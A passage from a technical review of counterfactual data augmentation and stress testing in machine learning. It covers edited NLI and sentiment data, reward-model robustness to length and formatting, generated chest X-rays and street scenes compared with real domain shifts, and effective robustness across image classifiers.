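Training on insertions gave the best accuracy on insertions but by far the worst on negation, 55.0% compared with 69.3% for training on ordinary data. The negation test had only 80 examples, so that gap is about 11 examples, but the same model also scored more than 7 points lower on word swaps and 8 points lower on number changes.

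The damage depended on how much of the training data was edited. In a second experiment with 7,000 examples, of which only 10% were edited, the insertion-trained model and the ordinary one both scored about 77% on negation. The ordinary examples apparently kept the model using features that the edits didn't change.

The type of edit matters just as much when the edits are used as a test. The insertion-trained model would rank first in this table on a stress test made only of insertions, but last on one made only of negations. If a developer has trained a model on the type of edit the test uses, a high score may partly reflect practice on that type. Reporting accuracy separately for each type and keeping some types out of training would reveal this. The low agreement between Kaushik's editors suggests that asking several people to revise each example is an easy way to get more varied edits.

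On MNLI, accuracy rose as Joshi and He included more types of edit while keeping the dataset at 1,400 examples. But edited examples beat ordinary ones only in datasets of fewer than about 2,000. On yes/no questions about a passage, adding more edited data worsened results in a new domain.

Better pretraining also reduced the benefit. On MNLI, training on edited examples raised BERT's accuracy from 59.7% to 60.2% but lowered RoBERTa's from 73.8% to 70.0%. Current models were trained on far more text than either, so there is little reason to expect the gains from 2019 to carry over to them.

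### Counterfactuals written by machines

In early attempts to replace the human editors, Kaushik and colleagues revised film reviews with four style-transfer methods, which rewrite a positive text as a negative one or the reverse. Every classifier was more accurate in every out-of-domain test when trained on the human revisions than on those from any of the four methods. On Amazon reviews, BERT's accuracy was 83.3% with human revisions and between 61.8% and 78.4% with automatic ones.

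Kaushik and colleagues write that the automatic revisions often beat an equal amount of original data, but in their own results this happened in only 8 of 48 comparisons, and never on Amazon reviews.

By 2022, language models wrote better revisions, and researchers no longer insisted on minimal edits. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 on positive film reviews and another on negative ones. The positive copy revised each negative sentence by writing a new one that had to include the original's main concepts, such as "movie" and "plot devices". The researchers then trained RoBERTa on 8,173 original sentences plus 2,203 counterfactuals from one of five sources, repeating the training 30 times for each source. The contrast sets here are Gardner and colleagues' expert-edited film reviews.

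| Source of counterfactuals | Film reviews | Contrast sets | Average of Twitter, Yelp and Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.2% | 86.9% | 87.7% |
| Automatic removal or replacement of key words | 91.7% | 86.7% | 86.8% |
| Automatic swaps for antonyms | 92.7% | 89.4% | 87.6% |
| NeuroCounterfactuals, looser version | 92.6% | 88.2% | 88.5% |
| NeuroCounterfactuals, closer version | 92.9% | 90.0% | 88.5% |
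| Human editors | 93.1% | 92.8% | 88.9% |

The human edits did best on average and the looser machine rewrites came close, but no source improved out-of-domain performance by much more than a point. The first row also had fewer training examples than the others. Howard and colleagues didn't compare the counterfactuals with 2,203 extra ordinary sentences. That kind of comparison had overturned the earlier claims about inference.

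These six training sets are a better test of whether contrast sets predict out-of-domain accuracy than the five models of 2019, because the architecture stays the same. Accuracy on the contrast sets has a Kendall's τ of 0.60 with average out-of-domain accuracy, compared with 0.33 for accuracy on ordinary film reviews. This is mildly encouraging, but six training sets are too few to establish that contrast sets are predictive. Antonym swaps were an exception, since they raised the contrast-set score by 2.6 points but did not improve accuracy in new domains.

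Edits can also be useful for training even if they aren't valid tests. Howard and colleagues checked a sample of the closer rewrites by hand and found that only about half had reversed the sentiment, so they advise against using these rewrites as test cases.

Sachdeva, Tutek and Gurevych (2023), in *CATFOOD*, moved even further from minimal edits. They studied extractive question answering, in which a model finds the answer to a question within a passage. For each question in the SQuAD dataset, their system retrieved a related passage and had a language model write a new question and answer for it. They filtered out questions that couldn't be answered from the passage, then added roughly 50,000 to 70,000 of the new examples to the training data of a small RoBERTa model.

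On six other question-answering datasets, the share of exactly correct answers rose by an average of 1.9 to 4.2 percentage points, depending on which language model wrote the examples. Examples from an older system that stayed closer to the original questions raised it by 2.9 points. Examples from each of the six language models improved accuracy on most of the datasets, but those from the model with the largest average gain slightly reduced accuracy on questions about news.

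Sachdeva and colleagues link the gains to the diversity of the new questions, but the relation is weak. Across the seven generators, the correlation between the average gain and the similarity of new to original questions is only τ = −0.33. The baseline had no extra data, so the gains might come from training on tens of thousands of additional passages and questions, whether or not they are counterfactuals.

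Language models aren't the only way to automate the editing. Plyler and Chi (2025), in *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, let a classifier choose what to edit. Their classifier for beer reviews selects one sentence from each review and predicts the rating for a single aspect, such as smell, from that sentence alone. It can easily choose a sentence about taste by mistake, because people who like a beer's smell tend to like its taste. The method tries to correct this by repetition:

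1. Train the classifier on the original reviews.
2. In each review, replace the sentence it selects with one that it selected from a review with the opposite label.
3. Train a new classifier on the original and edited reviews together.
4. Repeat from step 2 with the new classifier until its selections settle.

If the classifier usually selects smell sentences, the edits break the link between taste and the label, and the next classifier makes fewer mistakes. For smell, the share of selected sentences that human annotators had also marked rose from 56.0% to 77.8% after one round and 93.6% by the end. For hotel cleanliness, the share barely changed, from 55.8% to 56.0%.

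Plyler and Chi prove convergence in a simplified case, provided that the first classifier's error rate is below a threshold. Above that threshold, the process reinforces the classifier's errors. For example, a classifier that mostly selects sentences about taste when it should select sentences about smell will edit the taste sentences, which breaks the link between smell and the label and makes the classifier more confident in its mistake. The experiments measured agreement with human annotators, not accuracy in a new domain, so they show that the method can find the right sentences but not whether this makes a classifier more robust.

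### Reward models

Recent work applies these ideas to reward models. People tend to prefer answers that are longer or better formatted, so a reward model can learn to give higher scores to answers just for being long or using bullet points.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses two kinds of training pair. For one kind, a language model rewrites an answer to make it better or worse in one respect that matters, such as factual accuracy, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version. These are label-flipping pairs applied to reward modeling, and they have the same weakness as earlier ones because the rewrite may also change the formatting.

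Pairs labelled as ties are meant to correct that. The method takes two answers to one question and attaches them to an unrelated question. Neither answer is useful there, so neither deserves a higher score, however well organised it looks. The reward model learns that bullet points shouldn't raise the score unless the content is relevant. A tie works like a label-preserving edit, because it teaches the model which differences to ignore. Training on both kinds of pair addresses a gap in the film review experiments, where no examples directly taught a model that genre didn't matter.

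*DynaCF* (2026) measures sensitivity to surface features during training. It rewrites the preferred answer to remove formatting, padding or a particular tone, and leaves the rejected answer alone. Let m be the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's score, and $m^{cf}$ the same margin after the rewrite. The method records the change in the margin and whether the rejected answer now wins:

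$$\Delta = |m - m^{cf}|, \qquad F = \mathbf{1}[m^{cf} < 0].$$

If the preferred answer scores 3 and the rejected one scores 1, the margin is 2. If removing the preferred answer's bullet points lowers its score to 0.5, the margin becomes −0.5, so Δ is 2.5 and F is 1.

F is also 1 when the reward model ranks the pair wrongly both before and after the rewrite, so it is not exactly a flip rate. When no valid rewrite exists, the method sets the example's sensitivity to zero. That may be harmless in training, but a test that did the same would count every answer it couldn't edit as evidence of stability.

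*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) separates a reward model's internal features into causal and non-causal parts. On preferred answers to mathematics problems, the model's average reward hardly varied with length, with a standard deviation of 0.03 across length groups. Because this compares different answers, it can't confirm counterfactual invariance, which is how Wang and colleagues define an unbiased reward model.

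## Generated counterfactuals compared with real scanner and patient shifts

Researchers can check directly whether edited test cases predict robustness by testing the same classifiers on edited images and on real images from the new domain, then comparing the two changes in performance. Stammel and colleagues did this for chest X-rays and mammograms. The opening section used their scanner results to show that two correlation measures can disagree. The study also covers shifts between men and women, shifts in scanner and sex together, and three mammography scanners.

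### How the study worked

Stammel and colleagues trained classifiers to detect pneumonia in adults using chest X-rays from PadChest, a public collection of more than 160,000 images. They trained the classifiers on images from one make of scanner, Philips or IDC, and tested them on images from the other. They did the same with men and women. They then changed both attributes at once, for example by training on men scanned with Philips equipment and testing on women scanned with IDC equipment.

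The mammograms came from EMBED, a collection of more than 290,000 images, and the classifiers sorted breasts into four standard density categories. All of these classifiers were trained on images from one scanner, the Selenia Dimensions, and tested on images from three others.

Each experiment used two convolutional networks (ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121) and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16), each with three random seeds, for a total of nine classifiers per test group.

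A causal generator of the kind described earlier, a hierarchical variational autoencoder, produced the edited images. For chest X-rays, it assumes two recorded causes:

scanner → image ← sex

For mammograms, the scanner is the only variable in the graph. For chest X-rays, the graph doesn't include pneumonia, so a generated image can retain signs of it only through the code that the encoder extracts from the original X-ray.

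Stammel and colleagues matched the real test groups by age and by how common each label was. Matching the labels matters for chest X-rays because they measured performance by *average precision* (AP). Precision is the share of flagged patients who really have pneumonia, and AP averages it as the classifier's threshold is lowered to catch more cases. A classifier that scores patients at random has an AP of about 2% if 2% of them have pneumonia and about 4% if 4% do. Without matching, AP could therefore change even if the new scanner had no effect on the classifier's performance. For mammograms, they used AUC, averaged over the four density categories.

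The study compared the generated images with five ordinary perturbations of the original test images: gamma correction, higher contrast, higher brightness, sharpening and blur. These were stronger than typical training augmentations, but they were not a very strong baseline because the classifiers had already trained with colour jitter and blurring, which gave them some robustness to such changes.

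### Errors in each test group

The table gives the mean absolute error between the predicted and real change in performance, in points of AP for X-rays and AUC for mammograms. It leaves out contrast changes, which never had the lowest error on their own.

| Tested on | Generated counterfactuals | Gamma | Brightness | Sharpness | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philips | 1.7 | 4.2 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 4.5 |
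| IDC | 3.2 | 4.3 | 8.6 | 4.1 | 3.1 |
| Men | 1.3 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| Women | 1.1 | 1.7 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| Men, Philips | 0.3 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Women, Philips | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Men, IDC | 0.9 | 4.4 | 1.3 | 4.1 | 1.7 |
| Women, IDC | 3.2 | 8.4 | 11.8 | 8.3 | 12.2 |
| Mammograms, Senograph 2000D | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Mammograms, Lorad Selenia | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
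| Mammograms, Clearview CSm | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.8 |

The counterfactuals had the lowest error in nine of the 11 groups. They had the highest error on Lorad mammograms, though all the errors there were under a point. On IDC X-rays, blur had a very slightly lower error but wrongly predicted a drop in performance. Performance rose on the real IDC images, and only the counterfactuals predicted this.

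The counterfactuals also predicted the correct direction of change for Philips, for all four combinations of scanner and sex, and for all three mammography scanners. Performance fell on men, and the counterfactuals reflected this better than the perturbations did. On women, no test followed the real changes consistently. The counterfactuals still had the smallest average error on women, but the real changes were small, which makes a small error easier to achieve.

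Predicting the size of a change was harder. On Senograph 2000D mammograms, the loss was smaller on the generated images than on the real ones. The counterfactual forecast had an error of 3.1 points, barely better than the 3.3 points for gamma correction.

### Correlations within and between groups

Stammel and colleagues also correlated the predicted changes with the real ones, pooling all the test groups for each type of shift. The last column of the next table gives the lowest average *within-group* Kendall's τ that is compatible with the pooled figure. That column is not from the paper.

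| Shift | Pearson r | Kendall's τ | Best ordinary perturbation | Lowest possible τ within a group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner | 0.93 | 0.49 | r = 0.30, τ = 0.13 | −0.08 |
| Recorded sex | 0.85 | 0.70 | r about 0.47, τ at most 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Scanner and sex | 0.95 | 0.83 | r = 0.44, τ = 0.43 | 0.26 |
| Mammography scanner | 0.69 | 0.53 | weak, not significant | −0.53 |

Pooling groups of models can produce a high Pearson correlation even if a test can't distinguish the models within each group. Suppose nine classifiers lose 5 points on average and nine others gain 5, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points in each group. A test that predicts the correct average and spread for each group, but assigns the individual forecasts at random within it, has an expected r of about 0.93, which is also the figure for the scanner shift.

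Kendall's τ allows a more exact check. As in the opening section's count for scanners, the 153 pairs for recorded sex include 81 across the two groups and 72 within them. A τ of 0.70 means that correctly ordered pairs outnumber wrongly ordered ones by about 107. Even if the test got all 81 pairs across the groups right, the remaining 26 must come from pairs within a group:

$$\tau_{\text{within}} \ge \frac{0.70 \times 153 - 81}{72} \approx 0.36.$$

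So for recorded sex the test has some ability to rank models facing the same shift, and the same is true of the combined shifts. The scanner figure, as already noted, is compatible with no ability at all, and the mammography figure leaves almost everything open. (These bounds assume nine classifiers per group, which gives 36 observations for combined shifts and 27 for mammography. The paper's original version gives 18 for every analysis, but its p-value for τ under combined shifts, below 10⁻¹¹, is too small for 18 observations.)

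The study's own motivation requires ranking models within a group. Stammel and colleagues begin from *underspecification*, the problem that models with similar performance on ordinary test data can fail in different ways elsewhere. A hospital with several equally good models and one new scanner needs to know which model to install. Knowing that all of them will lose a few points helps it decide whether to install any, but not which one to choose.

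Even a perfect ranking of the changes wouldn't be enough to choose the best model, because a model that drops from an AP of 40% to 35% is still better than one that drops from 30% to 29%. A developer should compare models by adding the predicted change to each one's original score, but the study's correlations don't measure how well that would work.

The p-values also make the evidence look stronger than it is. The paper gives p < 10⁻⁶ for the Pearson correlation under scanner shifts, a calculation that treats the 18 observations as independent. But the nine tests on Philips images all used the same patients, and if those patients were unusually difficult to diagnose, all nine classifiers would do worse. The experiment has only two groups of patients, and the two shifts are nearly the reverse of each other. If pneumonia is easier to detect on IDC images, classifiers will tend to improve when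 they move to IDC and get worse when they move to Philips, so predicting both changes correctly is not much stronger evidence than predicting one.

The experiments with combined shifts reuse the same dataset, scanners and sexes, so the 11 rows of the error table amount to far fewer than 11 independent tests.

### A favourable setting for the generator

The generator needed both Philips and IDC images to learn how they differ, but it did not need labels showing which patients had pneumonia. The method can therefore make up for missing diagnoses from a new scanner but not for missing images, so it can't simulate a scanner that nobody has used yet.

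The matching also helped by removing differences in age and label frequency, which the edits weren't designed to copy. Matching is sensible for checking whether the generator simulates a scanner correctly, but a hospital that buys a scanner may also see different patients. Both groups of X-rays also come from the same dataset, so the experiment provides little evidence about a move to a hospital that records diagnoses differently.

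Anyone with unlabelled images from the new scanner could skip the generator and estimate performance from those images directly. The classifier's average confidence on them is one simple estimate. Importance weighting, which Leest and colleagues tested on music subscribers, is another, though it would probably work poorly if no old image looked much like a new one. Stammel and colleagues did not compare their method with such estimators. In the revised paper, they reply that their perturbations represent common stress tests and are not an exhaustive set of methods for predicting performance. That is fair, but without the comparison, the study can't show whether training a causal generator is worth the effort when easier estimates are available.

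The control recommended earlier, in which the generator recreates each image with its attributes unchanged, is also missing. In *LANCE*, Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues (2023) ran this control for edited photographs, and a ResNet-50 scored 79.9% on both the originals and the reconstructions. It would be especially useful for IDC X-rays, where the classifiers did better on generated images. Still, the forecast for Philips came within 1.7 points of the real change, so artifacts probably weren't the main cause of the predicted drop there.

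The revised paper describes the counterfactuals as an informative signal for shifts that the generator can represent, and says this does not imply that they accurately predict arbitrary new conditions. It also states that the method assumes a known causal graph and identifiable counterfactuals. It leaves checks by radiologists and better measures of realism for future work.

Stammel and colleagues add that editing a patient's recorded sex may change both the effects of biological sex and features that merely correlate with sex in the data, such as differences in how the X-rays were taken. This makes it harder to explain why a classifier fails on women. It could help forecast how the classifier will perform on them, however, because real X-rays of women in the same dataset have those features too.

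### Street scenes in snow, fog and darkness

Few other studies measure performance on both generated and real shifts. LANCE had no real shifted test set. Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *RadEdit*, edited X-rays to remove collapsed lungs but keep the chest drains that doctors use to treat them. Their real test set had only 16 such images. They warn that a drop in performance on edited images may not reflect real-world performance, because the edits may be poor.

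In *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*, Loiseau, Vu and colleagues (2023) made a much larger comparison, using 40 models that label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, person and so on. The models were trained only on Cityscapes, a dataset of European streets. The researchers used an image generator, Stable Diffusion, to turn the label maps of Cityscapes validation scenes into new scenes with the same layout in snow, rain, fog or darkness, or in India. They then compared each model's score on these images with its score on real images of the same conditions.

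This is not strictly a counterfactual stress test, because the generator starts from random noise. The snowy scene has the same arrangement of cars and buildings as the original photograph but is not an edit of it, so the test can measure accuracy but not a flip rate. Loiseau and colleagues did build the test without real images of the target conditions, although Stable Diffusion's training data presumably included plenty of snow.

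They report a separate Pearson correlation for each shift, so pooling can't inflate the results:

| Test images | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| SDXL, a larger version | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| An older generator trained on real target images | – | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.83 | – |
| A physical simulation of fog | 0.82 | – | – | – | – |

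These correlations use raw scores instead of changes in score, so they partly reflect that better models tend to do better everywhere. Ordinary Cityscapes scores are therefore the right baseline. For fog, the correlation between ordinary scores and real performance was 0.78, slightly higher than the default generator's. At night, the generated images had more than twice the correlation of the ordinary scores. This is good evidence that generated images can help choose between models under a severe shift, which the X-ray study could not establish for scanners. However, many of the 40 models are closely related, such as several sizes of the same network.

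Switching to SDXL raised the correlation for India from 0.71 to 0.93, but the choice of generator made little difference for night. A developer without real images wouldn't know in advance which generator to trust. The correlations were also much less reliable for individual types of object. With the default generator, they ranged from 0.61 to 0.78 for cars but were 0.03 for walls in fog and −0.16 for bicycles in India. The overall score on generated scenes is therefore a poor basis for choosing a model when a team cares mainly about cyclists.

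Loiseau and colleagues found that about 500 generated images were enough for a stable correlation. They recommend using the method first to filter out weak models before testing on real data. Their main results are correlations, which don't establish that a model's performance drops as much in generated snow as in real snow. Simpler tests may also work well, since *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) found a very strong correlation between average performance on ordinary corruptions and performance on the same real bad-weather dataset.

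### When the generated change is too small or too large

*CNS-Bench* (2025) directly compares how much generated and real weather reduce accuracy, though for only one model, a ResNet-50 trained to recognise ten kinds of object. On generated snow, rain and fog, the model's accuracy stayed at around 95% up to a strength of 1.5 and began to fall at 2.0. Even at the highest strengths, it remained higher than on real photographs of the same weather.

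The paper suggests that the real photographs also differed in quality, size and noise. If so, the generated test measured the effect of weather correctly but underestimated the effect of moving to the real dataset. Stammel and colleagues reduced this problem by matching their real groups. Without such matching, a test that correctly measures the effect of one attribute can easily misjudge the effect of changing domains.

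A generator with adjustable strength creates another difficulty, because the ranking of models can depend on the strength chosen. *CNS-Bench* found this in a larger experiment without real images. When the edits made photographs look like paintings, an ordinary vision transformer beat the other architectures at a low strength but did worse at a high one. A ranking at one strength may therefore fail to predict the ranking in the real domain, even if the edits are realistic.

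Generated tests can also exaggerate a problem. *Dataset Interfaces* (2023) used Stable Diffusion to generate images of plates in the grass, and a standard image classifier recognised only 2% of them. The failures may be due to missing food rather than grass, because the plates in the classifier's training data usually had food on them and the generated plates were almost always empty.

When the researchers adapted the generator to the original dataset, its plates had food on them again, and accuracy was 90% without grass and 75% with it. On empty plates without grass, accuracy was 6%. A few real photographs of plates on tables and in grass, with and without food, confirmed that emptiness was the main problem. This real test was very small, but it was enough to correct a serious misreading of the generated one.

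### Rankings that carry over for one question and fail for another

Other recent work compares generated and real images without a clear domain shift, which can still help show when a ranking of models on generated data is likely to hold. *Synthetic CT as a First Safeguard for Choosing Medical VLMs* (2026) compared models' accuracy on synthetic and real lung scans. The models answered three questions: whether a nodule (a small lump) is present, how large it is, and which lobe it is in.

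The model that did best on synthetic scans also did best on real ones under all four prompts for presence and size, but under none of them for the lobe. Some of this agreement might have arisen because the synthetic nodules were based on nodules in the real datasets. The researchers therefore took each of the seven datasets in turn, removed the synthetic nodules based on it, chose the best model on the remaining synthetic scans, and tested that model on the dataset they had left out.

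| Question | Best synthetic model was also best on real scans | Accuracy lost by trusting the synthetic ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Is a nodule present? | 26 of 28 cases | 0.2 points |
| How large is it? | 19 of 28 | 7.0 points |
| Which lobe is it in? | 0 of 28 | 13.8 points |

The same generator was almost perfect for choosing a model to detect nodules but useless for choosing one to locate them. A developer who had checked the generator only on detection would not have discovered this problem.

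The robustness of ordinary models may also be easier to predict than that of models built or selected to do well on generated images. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) demonstrates an extreme case. The researchers trained a classifier on correctly labelled synthetic images and wrongly labelled real ones. It learned to tell the two kinds apart, so testing it only on synthetic data would not have revealed its poor performance on real images. This setup was deliberate, but a developer who repeatedly adjusts a model until it passes a generated test could cause a milder version of the same problem, because the model may learn to handle the generator's images in particular.

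## Comparisons across many models under natural shifts

Developers can use a generator to imitate a new scanner because they know what changed, but for many shifts nobody has that knowledge. When researchers repeated the procedure used to build ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 categories, classifiers did worse on the new photographs, and there was no list of changed attributes for a generator to reproduce.

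A stress-test score would be most valuable for natural shifts. It is worth computing only if it ranks models roughly correctly and adds information beyond ordinary test accuracy, which every developer already has. The large comparisons across models mostly use cruder tests than counterfactual edits, so much of their evidence is indirect.

### When general ability drives both scores

A prediction that is right on both versions of an input can't flip, so better models tend to have lower flip rates whatever cues they use. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) makes the same point about language models that answer one question in two languages: a perfectly accurate model is also perfectly consistent. Here are six invented classifiers:

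| Classifier | Ordinary accuracy | Flip rate | Accuracy in the new domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 22% | 60% |
| B | 70% | 18% | 60% |
| C | 80% | 16% | 70% |
| D | 80% | 12% | 70% |
| E | 90% | 10% | 80% |
| F | 90% | 6% | 80% |

Flip rate and accuracy in the new domain have a Pearson correlation of −0.93, and the flip rate orders every pair of classifiers correctly except those that tie in the new domain. But it adds nothing to ordinary accuracy, because subtracting 10 points from ordinary accuracy gives accuracy in the new domain exactly. If E had scored 77% in the new domain and F had scored 83%, the flip rate would have predicted a difference that ordinary accuracy did not.

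Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed a measure that removes the effect of general ability. They took models with no special robustness training and fitted a curve β that predicts accuracy under the shift from ordinary accuracy. The *effective robustness* of a model f is the part that the curve doesn't predict:

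$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{new}}(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_{\text{ordinary}}(f)).$$

With β(x) = x − 10 points, all six classifiers above have an effective robustness of zero. A developer has to consider effective robustness alongside ordinary accuracy, as with any measure of change.

### Corrupted photographs and new photographs

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet classifiers, all from 2020 or earlier, on both synthetic and natural changes. The synthetic changes included adversarial attacks, which make tiny pixel changes chosen to damage the prediction most, and 38 corruptions, such as blur and simulated fog. The natural changes included ImageNetV2 (the repeat of the original collection), ObjectNet (objects photographed in varied settings) and frames from two video collections.

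For models with no special robustness training, a line fitted to ordinary accuracy explained essentially all of the variation in accuracy on ImageNetV2 (r² = 1.00), 95% on ObjectNet and on one video set, and 83% on the other video set. No stress test could therefore have improved the predictions for ImageNetV2 by much.

The remaining models had robustness training or extra data, so some departed from the line. Among these, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to corruptions and −0.05 with effective robustness to adversarial attacks. A model's resistance to blur and noise was therefore a very weak predictor of how it handled new photographs.

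The weak correlations show that robustness to one kind of change can be nearly unrelated to robustness to another. They don't show that a well-chosen counterfactual edit would fail to predict robustness to domain shift, because corruption tests aren't counterfactual tests. Researchers don't choose blur for its ability to predict the label in the training data, and they usually measure average accuracy on the blurred images, not whether the model's predictions for each image and its blurred version agree.

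Robustness carried over better when the synthetic change resembled the natural one. Consecutive video frames look nearly identical to a person, but a classifier's prediction can change between them. They are therefore a natural version of a label-preserving edit. Taori and colleagues scored each model on one frame and then on the neighbouring frame it handled worst. Models trained against adversarial attacks, which are also small changes, had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one video set and 4.9 on the other. But the training had lowered their general accuracy, and the ResNet-50 models among them were on average 8.5 and 0.7 points less accurate on the worst frames of the two sets than a ResNet-50 without that training.

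Resemblance may also explain why ordinary corruptions tracked performance in real bad weather so well in the previous section's street-scene work, since simulated fog somewhat resembles real fog. A method that trains on heavily transformed images had an effective robustness of 11.2 points on a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects.

Some single corruptions, including brightness and Gaussian blur, were more closely related to the natural shifts than the average over all corruptions was. But training models on brighter or blurrier images didn't substantially improve their robustness to the new datasets. A test score can therefore help predict robustness even when training on the same corruption doesn't improve it.

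### Models that tie on the ordinary test

Another way to remove the effect of general ability is to compare models that have the same ordinary accuracy. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained 50 copies of one ImageNet classifier that differed only in their random seed. They were testing for underspecification, the problem that motivated Stammel and colleagues' X-ray study.

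| Test | Average accuracy | Standard deviation among the 50 copies |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 |
| Brightness, strongest setting | 60.7% | 0.3 |
| Contrast, strongest setting | 9.1% | 0.8 |
| Pixelation, strongest setting | 19.7% | 2.4 |

The copies' scores varied far more on some synthetic tests than on ObjectNet, the natural one. The best of 50 draws from a normal distribution is typically about 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, which is more than five points for pixelation but only about half a point for ObjectNet. So even with a stress test that ranked these copies perfectly for ObjectNet, a developer would have gained only about half a point over picking one at random. For a larger classifier with more pretraining, the same calculation gives about one point.

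Under other natural shifts, ordinary test scores predicted performance less well, leaving more room for stress tests to help. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models that predict eye pressure from genetic data, each using different representatives of the same clusters of correlated genes. All did about equally well on British patients, but their performance varied much more on non-British patients. The rank correlation between performance on the two groups was only 0.135. Ten copies of a classifier for diabetic eye disease also varied more on images from a type of camera not used in training than on the ordinary test set.

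These results don't conflict with the close linear relationship that Taori and colleagues found between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under shift. Their classifiers ranged from AlexNet, an early and fairly weak network, to some of the best of 2020, and over such a range differences in general ability outweigh everything else. When models have nearly the same ordinary accuracy, it can explain little of the difference in their robustness. A stress test has its best chance of being useful in this case, because a developer can't use ordinary accuracy to choose among the models.

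D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times on MNLI, the sentence-pair dataset. The 100 models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on the ordinary test. The stress tests included spelling errors, added negations and HANS, a set of pairs built so that overlapping words no longer indicate the right answer. Rank correlations between stress-test accuracy and ordinary accuracy ran from −0.07 to 0.43, so the stress tests measured something that ordinary accuracy mostly did not capture.

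The stress tests mostly measured different things, though. Accuracy with added negations had a rank correlation of about 0.5 with accuracy on another test that appends an irrelevant phrase, but only 0.1 with accuracy on HANS. A model that ranks first on one stress test may be average on another, so it's hard to believe that any single test could predict how models rank under every shift.

One of their tests did use paired edits. It replaced the profession in sentences such as "a doctor is walking" with "a man" or "a woman", then measured the difference between the model's similarity scores for the original and each of the two versions. Among 100 models with nearly the same accuracy on the task, the correlation between these differences and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Ordinary accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.21 with this measure. Paired edits can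 therefore reveal differences between models that ordinary accuracy doesn't show, but this experiment didn't test whether those differences affect accuracy in a new domain.

It would have been easy to go one step further. MNLI has a second test set drawn from genres of text that are absent from training, and D'Amour and colleagues ran all 100 models on it. Accuracy there had a rank correlation of 0.11 with ordinary accuracy. Their grid of correlations compares the stress tests with one another but leaves out the new genres, so it doesn't show whether any stress test would have been a better guide. (The scores on the new genres differed by less than a point, so there was little to predict in any case.)

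### Forecasts from unlabelled data

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of methods for forecasting accuracy under shift. It applies ten methods to 1,444 models and 29 shifted datasets. Every method uses unlabelled inputs from the new domain. One sets a confidence threshold using labelled data from the original domain, then predicts accuracy as the share of new inputs whose confidence exceeds it. Another predicts accuracy from how often different models agree.

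These methods aren't counterfactual tests either. The closest is *neighbourhood invariance*, which makes several altered versions of each new image and measures how often the predicted label stays the same. This score is roughly one minus a flip rate, but the images come from the new domain, and the alterations are general-purpose rather than targeted at a nuisance attribute. The table gives Spearman correlations between each score and true accuracy.

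| Dataset | What changes | Neighbourhood invariance | Confidence threshold | Agreement between models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | synthetic corruption | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| ImageNetV2 | new collection of photographs | 0.85 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| ObjectNet | setting and camera position | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| FMoW | year and region | 0.30 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Camelyon17 | hospital | −0.51 | 0.30 | −0.64 |
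| Waterbirds | background | −0.19 | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| CelebA | sex of people with blond hair | 0.03 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| CheXpert | patient group | −0.79 | 0.05 | −0.53 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that most current methods work on synthetic corruptions but generally fail on natural shifts. That is slightly too negative for neighbourhood invariance, which passed their threshold of 0.7 on three of the four corruption datasets and on 12 of the 23 other image datasets.

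The measure fails on the bottom three datasets in the table, which all test models on a group for which a misleading association no longer holds. In CelebA, most blond people in the training photographs are women, and the test group consists of blond men. Yu and colleagues point out that classifiers tend to call these men "not blond" with high confidence. Cropping or shifting the photograph won't change such a prediction, so the model looks stable even though it is wrong. On CheXpert, the models whose predictions changed least were generally the least accurate.

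An edit that changed the person's sex and kept the hair would probably expose the problem at once. The failure on CelebA is therefore a reason to be wary of generic edits, but little evidence against edits aimed at the right attribute. Yu and colleagues support this reading with a further check on PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. The forecasts worked well when they made groups from single categories, with no misleading association.

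The figures for the bottom three datasets are less reliable than they look. Each is based on 30 models, but these are only six distinct types, made by combining two architectures with three kinds of pretraining, and each type was run with five seeds. The CelebA test group has only 180 photographs.

A bigger gap is that *ODP-Bench* doesn't include ordinary accuracy among its ten methods. The lines Taori and colleagues fitted for ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet suggest it would have been very hard to beat on those datasets. *ODP-Bench* shows that models with stable predictions are often more accurate under natural shifts, but it can't show that measuring stability tells a developer anything beyond what ordinary accuracy already does.

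Counterfactual stress tests also have a limitation that neighbourhood invariance lacks. They usually edit inputs from the original domain, and a model that is stable there may not be stable in a new domain. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (2022) found that many algorithms made a network's internal features invariant across the training domains but not on unseen ones. Errors in the unseen domains were lower when the features were invariant there too.

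### Models that use only causes

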